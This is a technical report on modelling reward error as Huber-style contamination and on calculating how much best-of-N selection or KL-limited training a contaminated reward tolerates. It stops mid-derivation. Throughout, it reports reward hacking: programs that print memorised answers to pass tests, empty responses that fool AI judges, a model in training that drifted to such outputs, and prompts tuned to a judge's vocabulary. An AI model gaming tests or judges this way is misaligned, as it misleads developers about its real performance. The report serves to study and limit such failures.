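# Contamination models of reward error and the breakdown point of optimization

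## Reward error and the robust statistics needed to study it

Developers train AI systems and choose among their outputs using a reward, a number that rates how good each response is. The reward only approximates what the developers want, so a system that scores very highly may have found the few responses that the reward badly overrates, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. A contamination model treats reward error as a mixture in which most responses carry modest, ordinary error and a small fraction carry error of any size. The form of the model comes from robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with data sets in which some values are wrong. Statisticians ask how large the wrong fraction can grow before an estimate becomes worthless. Researchers can similarly ask how large the badly rated fraction can be before optimizing a reward does more harm than good.

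No single paper seems to set out the whole framework. The statistical theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s, the work on rewards for language models is recent, and some of the links between the two are short derivations rather than published results.

### A coding assistant scored by tests

A coding assistant is a language model that writes programs on request. The true value of a program, V, is how well it does the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. No automatic procedure measures V directly, so the developer runs a suite of tests and records the fraction that the program passes. That fraction is the proxy reward, U, and the reward error is X = U − V. A sound program that fails a badly written test has a negative error. A program that detects the test inputs and prints memorised answers has U = 1 and V near 0, so its error is close to 1.

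The base policy is the assistant's probability distribution over possible programs before any optimization. Optimization moves probability towards programs with high U. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N programs from the base policy, tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of programs that reach the user without changing the model.

If no two programs tie, best-of-N multiplies a program's probability under the base policy by N·p^(N−1), where p is the fraction of base-policy programs that it outscores. This multiplier is the density ratio. The factor N arises because the program has N chances to be drawn, and p^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 draws all score lower. With N = 16, the ratio is close to 16 for the top-scoring programs and about 1/2,000 for a program in the middle of the ranking.

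The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence summarizes all these ratios in one number, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the optimized policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-N the logarithm is log N + (N−1)·log p, and log p averages −1/N over the winners, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. That gives 1.8 nats for N = 16, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Test suites often produce ties, and if the developer breaks them at random, the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

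Developers can also change the model itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the expected score. For the coding assistant, the test score can replace the reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained on the score alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual remedy is to maximize the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. Here τ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

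However, the KL penalty limits only the average log density ratio, which can stay small even when the ratio for one program is very large. Suppose the base policy writes a program once in a million attempts, and training raises its probability to one in a hundred while leaving the other programs in their old proportions. The density ratio for that program is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats. Best-of-N cannot produce this increase unless N is at least 10,000, because its density ratio never exceeds N. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in how much probability they give a rare exploit.

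### Huber's mixture

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model for data that are mostly good, which Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, presents as the starting point of the field. The observations follow the distribution

(1 − ε)F + εG

where F is the distribution that the statistician believes in, often the normal, ε is a small fraction, and G is any distribution whatever. As Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts it, an observation is good with probability 1 − ε but "may be anything" with probability ε. Applied to a reward, the observation is the error X of a response drawn from the base policy. F then covers the everyday inaccuracy of the tests, G covers the memorised answers and whatever else nobody foresaw, and ε is the contamination rate.

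Leaving G free was a deliberate choice. John Tukey had earlier studied a mixture in which the bad observations came from a normal distribution with three times the usual spread. Hampel reports that at ε = 0.1 this mixture cut the efficiency of the mean to about 70%, equivalent to losing about three observations in every ten, but thought the spread too mild to be realistic. Gross errors come from misplaced decimal points, copying slips and measurements of the wrong population, and have no common shape. From reports on engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data, Hampel concluded that 5–10% of wrong values was the rule rather than the exception. A guarantee that holds for every G avoids having to guess the distribution of errors that nobody has yet seen. The case for leaving G free is, if anything, stronger for rewards, because a developer who could specify the distribution of exploits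 could probably repair the tests.

Guarantees against the worst G are pessimistic, since real contamination may be far milder. The mixture also describes only one kind of error. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, contrast it with shifts that move every observation slightly, as when two hospitals use different imaging techniques. They prove that, for estimating a normal mean under squared error, the sample mean has the lowest possible worst-case error under these small shifts, whereas it is a very poor estimator under Huber's model. A test suite that scores every program slightly too high has an error of the small-shift kind. If the excess is the same for every program, it does not change which one best-of-N selects.

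### Influence and breakdown

An estimator is a rule T that turns a distribution, or a sample from it, into a number. Frank Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968 introduced two ways to measure how contamination affects such a rule. The influence function concerns tiny amounts. Mix a fraction t of contamination, all located at a single point x, into the distribution F, see how far the estimate moves, and divide by t as t shrinks to zero:

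IF(x) = lim [T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

where Δₓ is the distribution that always yields x. For the mean, the contaminated value is (1−t)μ + tx, so the influence is x − μ and grows without limit as x moves away. The median behaves quite differently. Its influence is plus or minus 1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the data at the median m. For standard normal data that is 1.25 in either direction, and a value a million standard deviations out has no more effect than one just above the middle.

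The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed fraction of the data at each end before averaging, lies in between. With 10% trimmed from each end and standard normal data, its influence rises linearly until x is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre and stays at 1.60 beyond that. For the maximum, the influence can be infinite. If ordinary values never exceed some limit, contamination at a point above the limit moves the maximum all the way to that point, however small t is, so the shift divided by t grows without bound as t approaches zero.

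The breakdown point concerns large amounts of contamination. Hampel (1971) defined it for sequences of estimators in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. David Donoho and Huber later gave the finite-sample version, which Davies and Gather (2005) use in *Breakdown and Groups*. In this version, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n for which replacing k of the n values with arbitrary ones can drive the estimate arbitrarily far off. Some authors, including Loh, instead use the largest fraction that cannot do so, which is one observation fewer and makes no difference in large samples.

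Hampel's survey includes ten differences, in hours, between the extra sleep patients got from two drugs. Two of the differences are 1.3, four are smaller (0.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2) and four are larger (1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6). Suppose a clerk miscopies one of the 1.3s, first as 13 and then as 1,300.

| Summary | Original data | 1.3 becomes 13 | 1.3 becomes 1,300 | Bad values that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
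| Mean | 1.58 | 2.75 | 131.45 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2 of 10 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 5 of 10 |
| Maximum | 4.6 | 13 | 1,300 | 1 of 10 |

In large samples the breakdown point is 0 for the mean and the maximum, 10% for the 10% trimmed mean and one half for the median. One half is also the highest possible value for any estimator that shifts by the same constant as the data, because once half of the sample is bad, such an estimator has no basis for distinguishing the bad half from the good half. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove this and also cover every ranked value between the median and the maximum. The second-largest value withstands one bad observation, the third-largest two, and so on down to the median.

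### The maximum-bias curve

A breakdown point gives no information about the damage short of breakdown. For that, statisticians plot the largest error that a fraction ε of contamination can cause, for every ε, and call the result the maximum-bias curve. Loh derives it for the median of standard normal data. The worst G puts all its mass far out on one side, say the right. The lower half of the mixture then consists entirely of ordinary data, so the median b satisfies (1−ε)Φ(b) = ½, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below b. Hence

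b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1−ε)))

When one value in ten may be arbitrarily wrong (ε = 0.1), the median moves by at most 0.14 standard deviations. Loh also shows that no other estimator that shifts with the data has a smaller worst case. The median's worst case grows faster as ε rises, reaching 0.43 standard deviations at ε = 0.25, 0.97 at 0.4 and 2.06 at 0.49, and it has no bound at 0.5. For the mean, the worst case is infinite at every ε above zero.

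The breakdown point is the value of ε at which this curve becomes infinite. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls arriving at the idea as an indication of how far from the assumed model a straight-line approximation could be useful. The slope of the line comes from the influence function. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, explains that the worst bias for small ε is roughly ε times the largest influence. For the median at ε = 0.1, this gives 0.125, compared with the exact 0.140. Hampel's rule of thumb is that such lines are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it. That seems generous for the median, since at ε = 0.25, half its breakdown point, the line gives 0.31, more than a quarter below the true figure.

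### An optimizer searches for the bad data

In Huber's model, the contaminating distribution G can be arbitrary, but it supplies only a fraction ε of the observations an estimator receives. An optimizer changes that fraction by selecting outputs with high reward. If one in a hundred of the coding assistant's programs passes the tests with memorised answers, a user who receives a single draw gets such a program 1% of the time. A batch of 100 contains one on average, and because it has a perfect score, best-of-100 sampling will usually select it unless sound programs often score perfectly too.

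A short derivation of the influence function makes the comparison exact. If a tiny fraction t of responses with a very high score x is mixed in, one of them appears among the N draws with probability of about Nt and wins. The expected score of the best-of-N winner then rises by about Nt times the gap between x and the previous expected winning score, so the influence is N times that gap. At N = 1 this is the influence of the mean. Increasing N brings best-of-N closer to the maximum, the least robust summary in the table, but the developer sees only that the score has risen.

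The maximum is vulnerable mainly to errors that raise values. If we replace nine of the ten sleep measurements with huge negative numbers, the maximum still lies within the range of the original data. Similarly, best-of-N loses only one of its N candidates when a faulty test rejects a correct program, but a single overrated program can become its final choice.

Trimming the top scores can remove the best programs along with the erroneous scores. Robust estimation relies on the bulk of the data, and Hampel conceded in 1973 that it does not suit quantities such as average income, where the extreme values are real and matter. The advice for such cases was to take great care with the tails and "otherwise hope and pray". The older theory applies more directly to the preference labels that train a reward model, where bad data arrive passively and a suitable training loss can limit their influence.

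The definition of breakdown has to change too. A test score lies between 0 and 1, so no contamination can drive it to infinity, and the 2003 lecture notes point out that an estimator confined to such a range has a breakdown point of 1 by definition. The coding assistant can fail its users at much lower contamination rates. The breakdown point of optimization is therefore the smallest contamination rate at which optimizing at a given strength can leave the expected true value V no higher than under the base policy.

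## Writing down a contamination model for a particular reward

To apply Huber's mixture to a real reward, a developer has to specify which distribution of responses ε refers to, which errors count as contamination, how much harm a contaminated response can do, and how the errors arise. Each choice can change the answer by a large factor, and published error rates rarely come with all four specified. The definitions and theorems below come from the literature, and the small worked examples are calculations added here to connect them.

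### Which responses, and which errors

The easiest reward to model is a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. The error X is 1 when the verifier accepts a wrong response (a false positive) and −1 when it rejects a right one (a false negative). False positives are the natural errors to treat as contamination because optimization moves probability towards whatever the verifier accepts.

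The contamination rate ε is then the probability that a response drawn from the base policy is both wrong and accepted. Researchers usually report the false-positive rate, which is the probability that a wrong response is accepted. Multiplying this rate by the fraction of the base policy's responses that are wrong gives ε. A false-positive rate of 10% means ε = 5% for a model that is wrong half the time and ε = 1% for a model that is wrong one time in ten.

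The value of ε depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a maths checker that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. The checker rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or above. Overall, it accepted 16% of the 1,287 cases, but that figure reflects how many large answers the test set contained. On primary-school arithmetic, the same flaw would contribute almost nothing to ε.

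An average over prompts can also hide where the errors are. Suppose ε averages 1%. If it is 1% on every prompt, a batch of 100 responses to one prompt contains at least one contaminated response 63% of the time. If instead one prompt in a hundred has a verifier that accepts everything and the others are sound, only 1% of batches are affected. Test suites seem closer to the second case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that in one collection of programming exercises, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. ε is therefore worth estimating separately for different kinds of prompt.

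For a reward with a continuous scale, the developer must also choose the threshold above which an error counts as contamination. Suppose the coding assistant's tests overrate 2% of its programs by more than 0.2, and 0.5% by more than 0.8. With the threshold at 0.2, ε is 2% and the ordinary distribution F includes only errors of up to 0.2. With the threshold at 0.8, ε falls to 0.5%, but F includes errors of up to 0.8, which best-of-N can exploit too. Both descriptions are correct, so the developer can calculate the guarantee under each and use the better one.

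The contamination model depends on what V means. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning. Even a formal proof checker has this problem. The core of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not express the intended problem. One audit in the survey reported 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks, including some vacuously true statements.

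### A limit on the harm

Huber placed no limit on the size of a bad observation. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, show that under the same assumption, Q-learning's estimates of each action's long-run reward can end up arbitrarily far from the true values, however small the probability ε that a reward is corrupted. In their example, the right action gives a reward of d and the wrong one −d, but with probability ε an attacker replaces these rewards with −C and C. The right action's average observed reward is then (1 − ε)d − εC, and it looks worse than the wrong action once C exceeds (1 − ε)d/ε. With d = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, C would have to exceed 1.9, so the attack fails if observed rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

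V needs its own lower bound, because limiting the proxy reward does not limit the damage done by the response itself. Suppose the base policy's programs have an average true value of 0.5, and optimization without contamination would raise it to 0.8. If contaminated programs are useless (V = 0), they can make up 37.5% of the optimized output before the average falls back to 0.5. If they might delete the user's files, and the developer rates that at −10, the limit is 2.8%. With no lower bound on V, any share of contamination, however small, could bring the average below 0.5.

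### Fixed, redrawn and adaptive errors

Some errors exist before optimization begins. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) writes that when a weak test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time. The tolerance flaw that Xin found is another such error. Other models redraw the error at each query. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) assume that each verdict flips at random, with one probability for right responses and another for wrong ones.

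Repeating a check can filter out random false positives but not fixed ones, which recur every time the same response is checked. If a verifier accepts wrong responses at random 10% of the time, requiring three independent acceptances cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, though it also rejects more right responses. The errors of AI judges, language models that grade responses, fall somewhere between random and fixed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked one judge to reason step by step and took a majority vote of five verdicts on responses with no content. The false-positive rate fell from 51% to 5% on one benchmark and rose from 88% to 96% on another.

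A third possibility is that an adversary chooses the errors after seeing the data. Maity and Mitra contrast this strong contamination, in which the adversary can corrupt up to a fraction ε of the observations, with Huber's model, in which each observation is corrupted with probability ε. For best-of-50 with ε = 1%, 39% of batches contain at least one corrupted response under Huber's model. An adversary who corrupts 1% of the responses can place one in every second batch, which raises the figure to 50%. For best-of-100, the figures are 63% and 100%. The gap is modest at small N because the probability is at most εN in both cases.

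The developer should assume fixed errors for a test suite that was finished before the model produced any output. If the model can edit the test files, or an outsider can alter scores after reading the responses, the developer should assume strong contamination.

### What unlimited data leave undecided

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, study a learner who tries several options repeatedly, each with an unknown distribution of payoffs, and wants the one with the highest true median. The options, which the field calls arms, could be different instructions for the coding assistant, with each trial a scored program. With probability ε the learner sees a false payoff in place of the true one. The paper considers three adversaries:

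- An oblivious adversary fixes the distributions of false payoffs in advance. Chance decides which trials they affect.
- A prescient adversary picks the false payoffs knowing every true payoff, past and future, and which trials will be corrupted. Chance still decides which those are.
- A malicious adversary can also make corruption depend on the true payoff, provided that the overall rate stays at ε.

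The paper's bounds are the same for oblivious and prescient adversaries, so prescience gives the adversary no real advantage, but malice does. An oblivious adversary can shift the median only as far as Huber's model allows, which is 0.14 standard deviations for normal data with ε = 0.1. A malicious adversary can shift it by 0.25 standard deviations by corrupting only observations that would have fallen below the median and moving them far to the right. The observed median b then satisfies F(b) − ε = ½, where F(b) is the probability that a true payoff falls below b.

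Verifier errors look more like the malicious case. A false positive can occur only on a wrong response, so which observations are bad depends on the true value. An analysis that assumes errors are independent of the true value will be too optimistic.

More data doesn't remove any of these biases. If true payoffs are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the contamination is spread evenly over two strips of width c = ε/(1 − ε), one at each end, the learner sees an even spread over [−1 − c, 1 + c]. The learner would see the same distribution if the true payoffs were centred anywhere else between −c and c and different contamination filled the rest. Even infinitely many samples therefore narrow the true median only to the interval [−c, c], which is about ±0.11 at ε = 0.1. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identifiable.

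This limits comparisons between options. If two options have uncertainties of 0.11 each and their true medians differ by 0.15, Altschuler and colleagues show that no algorithm can be sure of picking the better one more than half the time. If every option has the same contamination, the medians stay in the same order, but a developer would need a reason to believe that the contamination is the same. Training with a verifier has a similar problem. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect accepted errors, so estimating ε requires an audit of true values.

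### A few corrupted states

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out how badly an agent that optimizes without limit can do when its reward has fixed errors. Their agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1 and an observed reward that may differ from it. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knew the true rewards.

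Their first theorem is that, with no restriction on the errors, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the errors change so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and any increase in its true reward in one is matched by an equal decrease in the other.

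The second theorem is more troubling because its assumptions favor the agent. At most q of the risky states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Two corrupt states are still enough to cause an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. Suppose there are 100 risky states, with observed rewards evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1. The state with the highest observed reward has a true reward of 0.01, and the state with the lowest has a true reward of 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward stays in the state with the highest observed reward and earns 0.01 per step, while choosing states at random would earn about 0.5. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can do just as badly, because it cannot learn which two states are corrupt.

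So 2% contamination can make optimization far worse than no optimization, and with more states the fraction can be arbitrarily small. But the example requires the errors to fall on exactly the wrong states and the agent to put all its probability on one state out of 100, a density ratio of 100 relative to random choice. With more states, the ratio has to be larger. Milder optimization may still work despite the same errors.

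Extra information can also let the agent recover the true rewards. A majority vote is enough if the agent can learn about each state from more than 2q others and at most q of them give corrupt readings. The equivalent for a language model would be a panel of verifiers whose errors differ. Such a panel may be hard to assemble. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading AI judges shared so many errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

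### Bad labels are not bad scores

With a learned reward model, it is also easy to confuse ε with the label corruption rate, which is the fraction of training comparisons that are wrong or malicious. This rate can be much higher or much lower than the fraction of responses that the trained model overrates, because every comparison adjusts parameters that all responses share. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of response features, and logistic regression on the feature differences between paired responses sets the weights.

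If an attacker controls 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the label corruption rate is 1%. In one attack, all 100 labels favour responses that contain a nonsense phrase found nowhere else in the data. No honest label counts against the phrase, so the weight on it can become very large. If the base policy writes the phrase once in a million responses, ε is one in a million.

In another attack, the 100 corrupted labels favour responses with bullet points. Suppose that only 50 honest comparisons are between a response with bullet points and one without, that they split evenly, and that the paired responses are otherwise alike. The bulleted response then wins 125 of the 150 comparisons, and the fitted weight is log(125/25), or about 1.6. The model therefore gives a bulleted response five-to-one odds of beating an equally good response without bullets. If the base policy uses bullet points 40% of the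 time, the reward overrates 40% of responses. This attack corrupts the same fraction of labels as the previous one, but its ε is 400,000 times larger.

Widespread random errors can be less harmful than either attack. If 10% of all labels flip at random, the chance that the better response wins a comparison changes from p to 0.1 + 0.8p. A probability above one half stays above one half, so with enough data the ranking does not change and there may be no badly overrated responses. Even perfect labels do not guarantee ε = 0, because the model must still extrapolate to responses unlike any in its training data.

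### Error rates measured so far

Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from a strong reasoning model and used GPT-4o to label them. More than 99% of the answers that three common checkers accepted were right, but the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average. Formatting causes many such failures. For one of the four checkers that Xin audited, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures.

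Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests cannot cover everything a program might do wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and confirmed each one by running it. AI judges also lean towards accepting. Zhao and colleagues gave AI judges ten responses with no content, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:". Llama-3-70B accepted these 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These are old models, and newer judges may do better.

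| Verifier | What the rate was measured over | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rule-based maths checkers | Answers sampled from one reasoning model | Under 1% of accepted answers wrong; 14% of right answers rejected | Huang and colleagues |
| Four maths checker configurations | Rewrites of reference answers with the same meaning | 5% to 46% not accepted | Xin |
| Rule-based maths checking | 226,000 rejected responses | 38.5% were right | Gupta and Joshi |
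| Original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises | Base-model programs that fail a larger set of tests | 15.3% accepted | Gupta and Joshi |
| SWE-bench Verified tests | Sampled tasks, each attacked repeatedly | A known wrong patch passes on 28.5% of tasks | Gupta and Joshi |
| A language model as verifier | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 33.6% false positives; 16.2% false negatives | Gupta and Joshi |
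| General-purpose AI judges | Ten empty responses on five benchmarks | 6% to 81% accepted, depending on the judge | Zhao and colleagues |

The division between rejecting and accepting has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts depends on what it checks and who built it. One reward model in their survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Of the repair tests that language models wrote for one project, 62% were defective because they rejected the reference solution.

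None of the rates in the table is ε, though some are close to it. For MBPP, inspection showed that only about half of the apparent false positives were really wrong. If half of the base model's programs fail the larger test set, ε is roughly 0.5 × 0.153 × 0.5, or 4%. The SWE-bench figure counts tasks on which a determined search succeeds, and it does not measure how often an ordinary model would write such a patch. The figures for empty responses are conditional on a response that a base policy may almost never give. If the policy answers with only "Thought process:" once in 100,000 attempts and the judge accepts 80% of these answers, they add only eight in a million to ε. But Zhao's team discovered the flaw because a model in training had begun to produce little else, so a tiny ε does not prove that a reward is safe to optimize.

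The rates also change with the model being checked. Huang and colleagues found that the checkers missed more right answers as that model grew stronger. In another study from the survey, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model and only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer who replaces the base policy therefore has to measure ε again.

### When every score is slightly wrong

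Suppose an AI judge adds 0.01 to the score for every hundred words. Every response then has a small error. A mixture is the wrong model here because ε is the fraction of responses that are contaminated, and any line between ordinary and contaminated responses would be arbitrary.

The better model here is the small shift studied by Chao and Dobriban, called a Wasserstein shift after a distance between probability distributions. Huber's model limits the probability that an observation has changed, whereas a Wasserstein shift limits the average size of the change or, in most of their results, its root mean square. The shift may be the same for every observation, vary independently between observations, or be coordinated across the whole sample. A length bonus varies with the response, so unlike a constant shift, it can change which response gets the highest reward.

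If every score is within δ of the true value, the response that best-of-N selects has a true value at most 2δ below that of the best response in the batch, so selection can do net harm only when the responses differ very little in quality. A limit on the average error does not guarantee this. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 could mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that 99% of scores are exact and 1% are off by a full point, as in the earlier example of the coding assistant with memorised answers.

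Everitt and colleagues considered the assumption that every observed reward is close to the true one, but noted that all their motivating examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. A reward that has both a small bias on every response and rare large errors needs a combined model, with the bias in F and the large errors in G.

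## Calculating how much contamination a given amount of selection tolerates

A developer with a contamination model can calculate how far to optimize before the contamination outweighs the benefit. Most of the calculations below make the pessimistic assumption that every contaminated response outscores every ordinary one, so they need only the contamination rate, the strength of optimization and the harm that a contaminated response does. This report derives the formulas for the contaminated share, the break-even point and the influence of a response. The closest published result is a bound in *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) on how much contamination can change the outcome of best-of-N.

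### The contaminated share

A batch of N responses contains no contaminated one with probability (1 − ε)^N. In every other batch a contaminated response wins, so the contaminated share under best-of-N is

s = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

The share is close to Nε when Nε is small, and never more than Nε. It reaches one half when N is about 0.69/ε, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. At ε = 0.001, the share is 1.6% for N = 16, 9.5% for N = 100 and 50% for N = 693.

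The formula overestimates the share if some ordinary responses outscore some contaminated ones. It also does so if ε varies between prompts and the developer uses the average, as in the earlier example where the errors fell on one prompt in a hundred.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, on a benchmark of tool use. If exploits always scored highest, the selected output would be an exploit more than half the time once N reached 116 for DeepSeek-V3 and 5 for R1-Zero. Both models are old, and the rates depend on how much opportunity the benchmark gives for cheating.

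Quantilization, another way to optimize, samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy. If ε is smaller than q, all the contaminated responses lie in that top fraction and make up ε/q of it. With q = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the share is 10%, close to the chance that best-of-100 returns a contaminated response. With ε = 1%, the top 1% is entirely contaminated, whereas best-of-100 still returns an ordinary response 37% of the time.

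If a selection method makes no response more than C times as probable as it was (a density ratio of at most C), the contaminated share is at most Cε, whatever the scores. C is N for best-of-N and 1/q for sampling from the top fraction q.

Training the model or editing its prompt does not give C an obvious value. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated prompt revision that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A short edit to a prompt can make a response thousands of times more probable, so limiting the edit's length does not limit the contaminated share.

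### Where the gain and the harm cancel

Suppose that best-of-N would raise the expected true value by Δ if no response were contaminated, and that a contaminated response is worth L less than the average response from the base policy. With a contaminated share s, optimization changes the expected true value by

(1 − s)Δ − sL

This is zero when s = Δ/(Δ + L). The earlier coding example, in which useless programs could make up 37.5% of the output, is the case Δ = 0.3 and L = 0.5. Substituting the formula for s under best-of-N gives the breakdown point of optimization:

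ε* = 1 − (L/(Δ + L))^(1/N)

Any other method with a density ratio of at most C has a breakdown point of at least Δ/(C(Δ + L)), where Δ is now the average gain from the ordinary responses the method selects.

For example, suppose the true values of ordinary responses follow a standard normal distribution, the reward ranks those responses correctly, and a contaminated response lies five standard deviations below the mean (L = 5). The clean gain Δ is then the expected maximum of N standard normal values.

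| N | Clean gain Δ | Contaminated share at break-even | Tolerated ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 26% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 33% | 0.41% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 39% | 0.050% |

(Contamination also lowers the base policy's own mean by 5ε, which the table ignores. Including it would raise the first tolerance to 2.0% and leave the others unchanged to two figures.)

Between N = 16 and N = 1,000, the clean gain less than doubles, but the tolerated contamination rate falls by a factor of 37. The expected maximum of N standard normal values never exceeds √(2 ln N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to bound what any selection rule can achieve. The number of chances to draw a contaminated response grows in proportion to N, so the tolerated rate falls almost as fast as 1/N.

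A developer who cannot change ε can still choose N. In this example, with ε = 0.001, the expected true value is 1.66 standard deviations above the base mean at N = 16, peaks at 1.90 near N = 53, and falls to 1.79 by N = 100. It reaches zero near N = 470 and −0.93 at N = 693, where half the winners are contaminated, even though the proxy reward rises over this whole range.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the selection strength beyond which true value declines. In this example, the threshold is at about a ninth of the N at which the entire gain is lost. Staying below the breakdown point is therefore a weak target, since a developer who drew 400 responses would still do better than the base policy, but about the last 350 draws would have made the result worse.

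Khalaf and colleagues also state that, under best-of-N, expected true value either moves in one direction or turns once as N grows. Their theorem covers any bounded true reward, which seems too broad. If responses in the top 10% by score are good, those in the top 1% are bad and those in the top 0.01% are good again, expected true value can rise, fall and rise again. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than a plot of average true value against a response's rank by score. In the worked example, this plot turns once, at the boundary between ordinary and contaminated responses. Gui and colleagues also note that averaging over easy and hard prompts can produce several turns even if each prompt has one.

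### Harm without limit, and no harm at all

The tolerance depends heavily on L. For best-of-100 with the same normal values, raising L from 5 to 50 lowers the tolerated ε from 0.41% to 0.049%, and raising it to 500 lowers it to 0.005%. If L has no upper limit, the breakdown point is zero, as it is for the mean in ordinary statistics. A single draw from the base policy gives a disastrous response at rate ε, while best-of-N gives one at a rate of about Nε, so for any N above 1 a sufficiently harmful response makes selection worse than a single draw.

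At the other extreme, contamination may strike responses regardless of their quality. Gui and colleagues assume this in their bound. Each response has a probability of receiving an arbitrary error, whatever its true value. To compare best-of-N with and without these errors, they imagine drawing the same N responses in both cases. If no response in the batch receives an arbitrary error, the two procedures choose the same winner, and otherwise the winners' true values can differ by at most the range of V. In the notation used here, contamination changes the expected true value by at most

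(V_max − V_min) × (1 − (1 − ε)^N)

The bound is reassuring for small N whatever form the scoring errors take. But in this model a contaminated response is no worse than average, so L = 0 and the break-even share is 100%. If contaminated responses outscore everything else, selection gradually becomes random and loses its benefit, but it never does worse than the base policy. Selection does net harm only if contaminated responses are worse than average, as a verifier's false positives usually are.

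Gui and colleagues found cases of net harm in real data. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the MBPP exercises with extended tests. For three of those six reward models, accuracy began to fall at N = 2, where N is the number of programs to choose from, and by N = 32 it was 8 to 17 percentage points lower than for a program taken at random. A fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, gave its best results at N = 2 and lost 6 points by N = 32.

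Knowing that large errors are rare gives a better guarantee than knowing only the mean squared error. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites an earlier result that the worst-case regret of best-of-N grows like the square root of the product of N and the mean squared reward error, up to logarithmic factors. If errors have size 1 and affect a fraction ε of responses, the mean squared error is ε and the regret could be of order √(Nε), which is 0.32 when ε = 0.001 and N = 100. The contamination bound is about 0.10 for the same values. The first bound is larger because it also covers smaller errors on one response in a hundred, which can have the same mean squared error and which best-of-100 would pick up in most batches.

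### What a KL budget allows

Training runs usually limit or penalize the KL divergence rather than the largest density ratio. The data-processing inequality shows how much divergence a contaminated majority requires. It states that sorting outcomes into groups cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. If the groups are "contaminated" and "ordinary", moving the contaminated share from ε to s requires a divergence of at least

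s ln(s/ε) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − ε))

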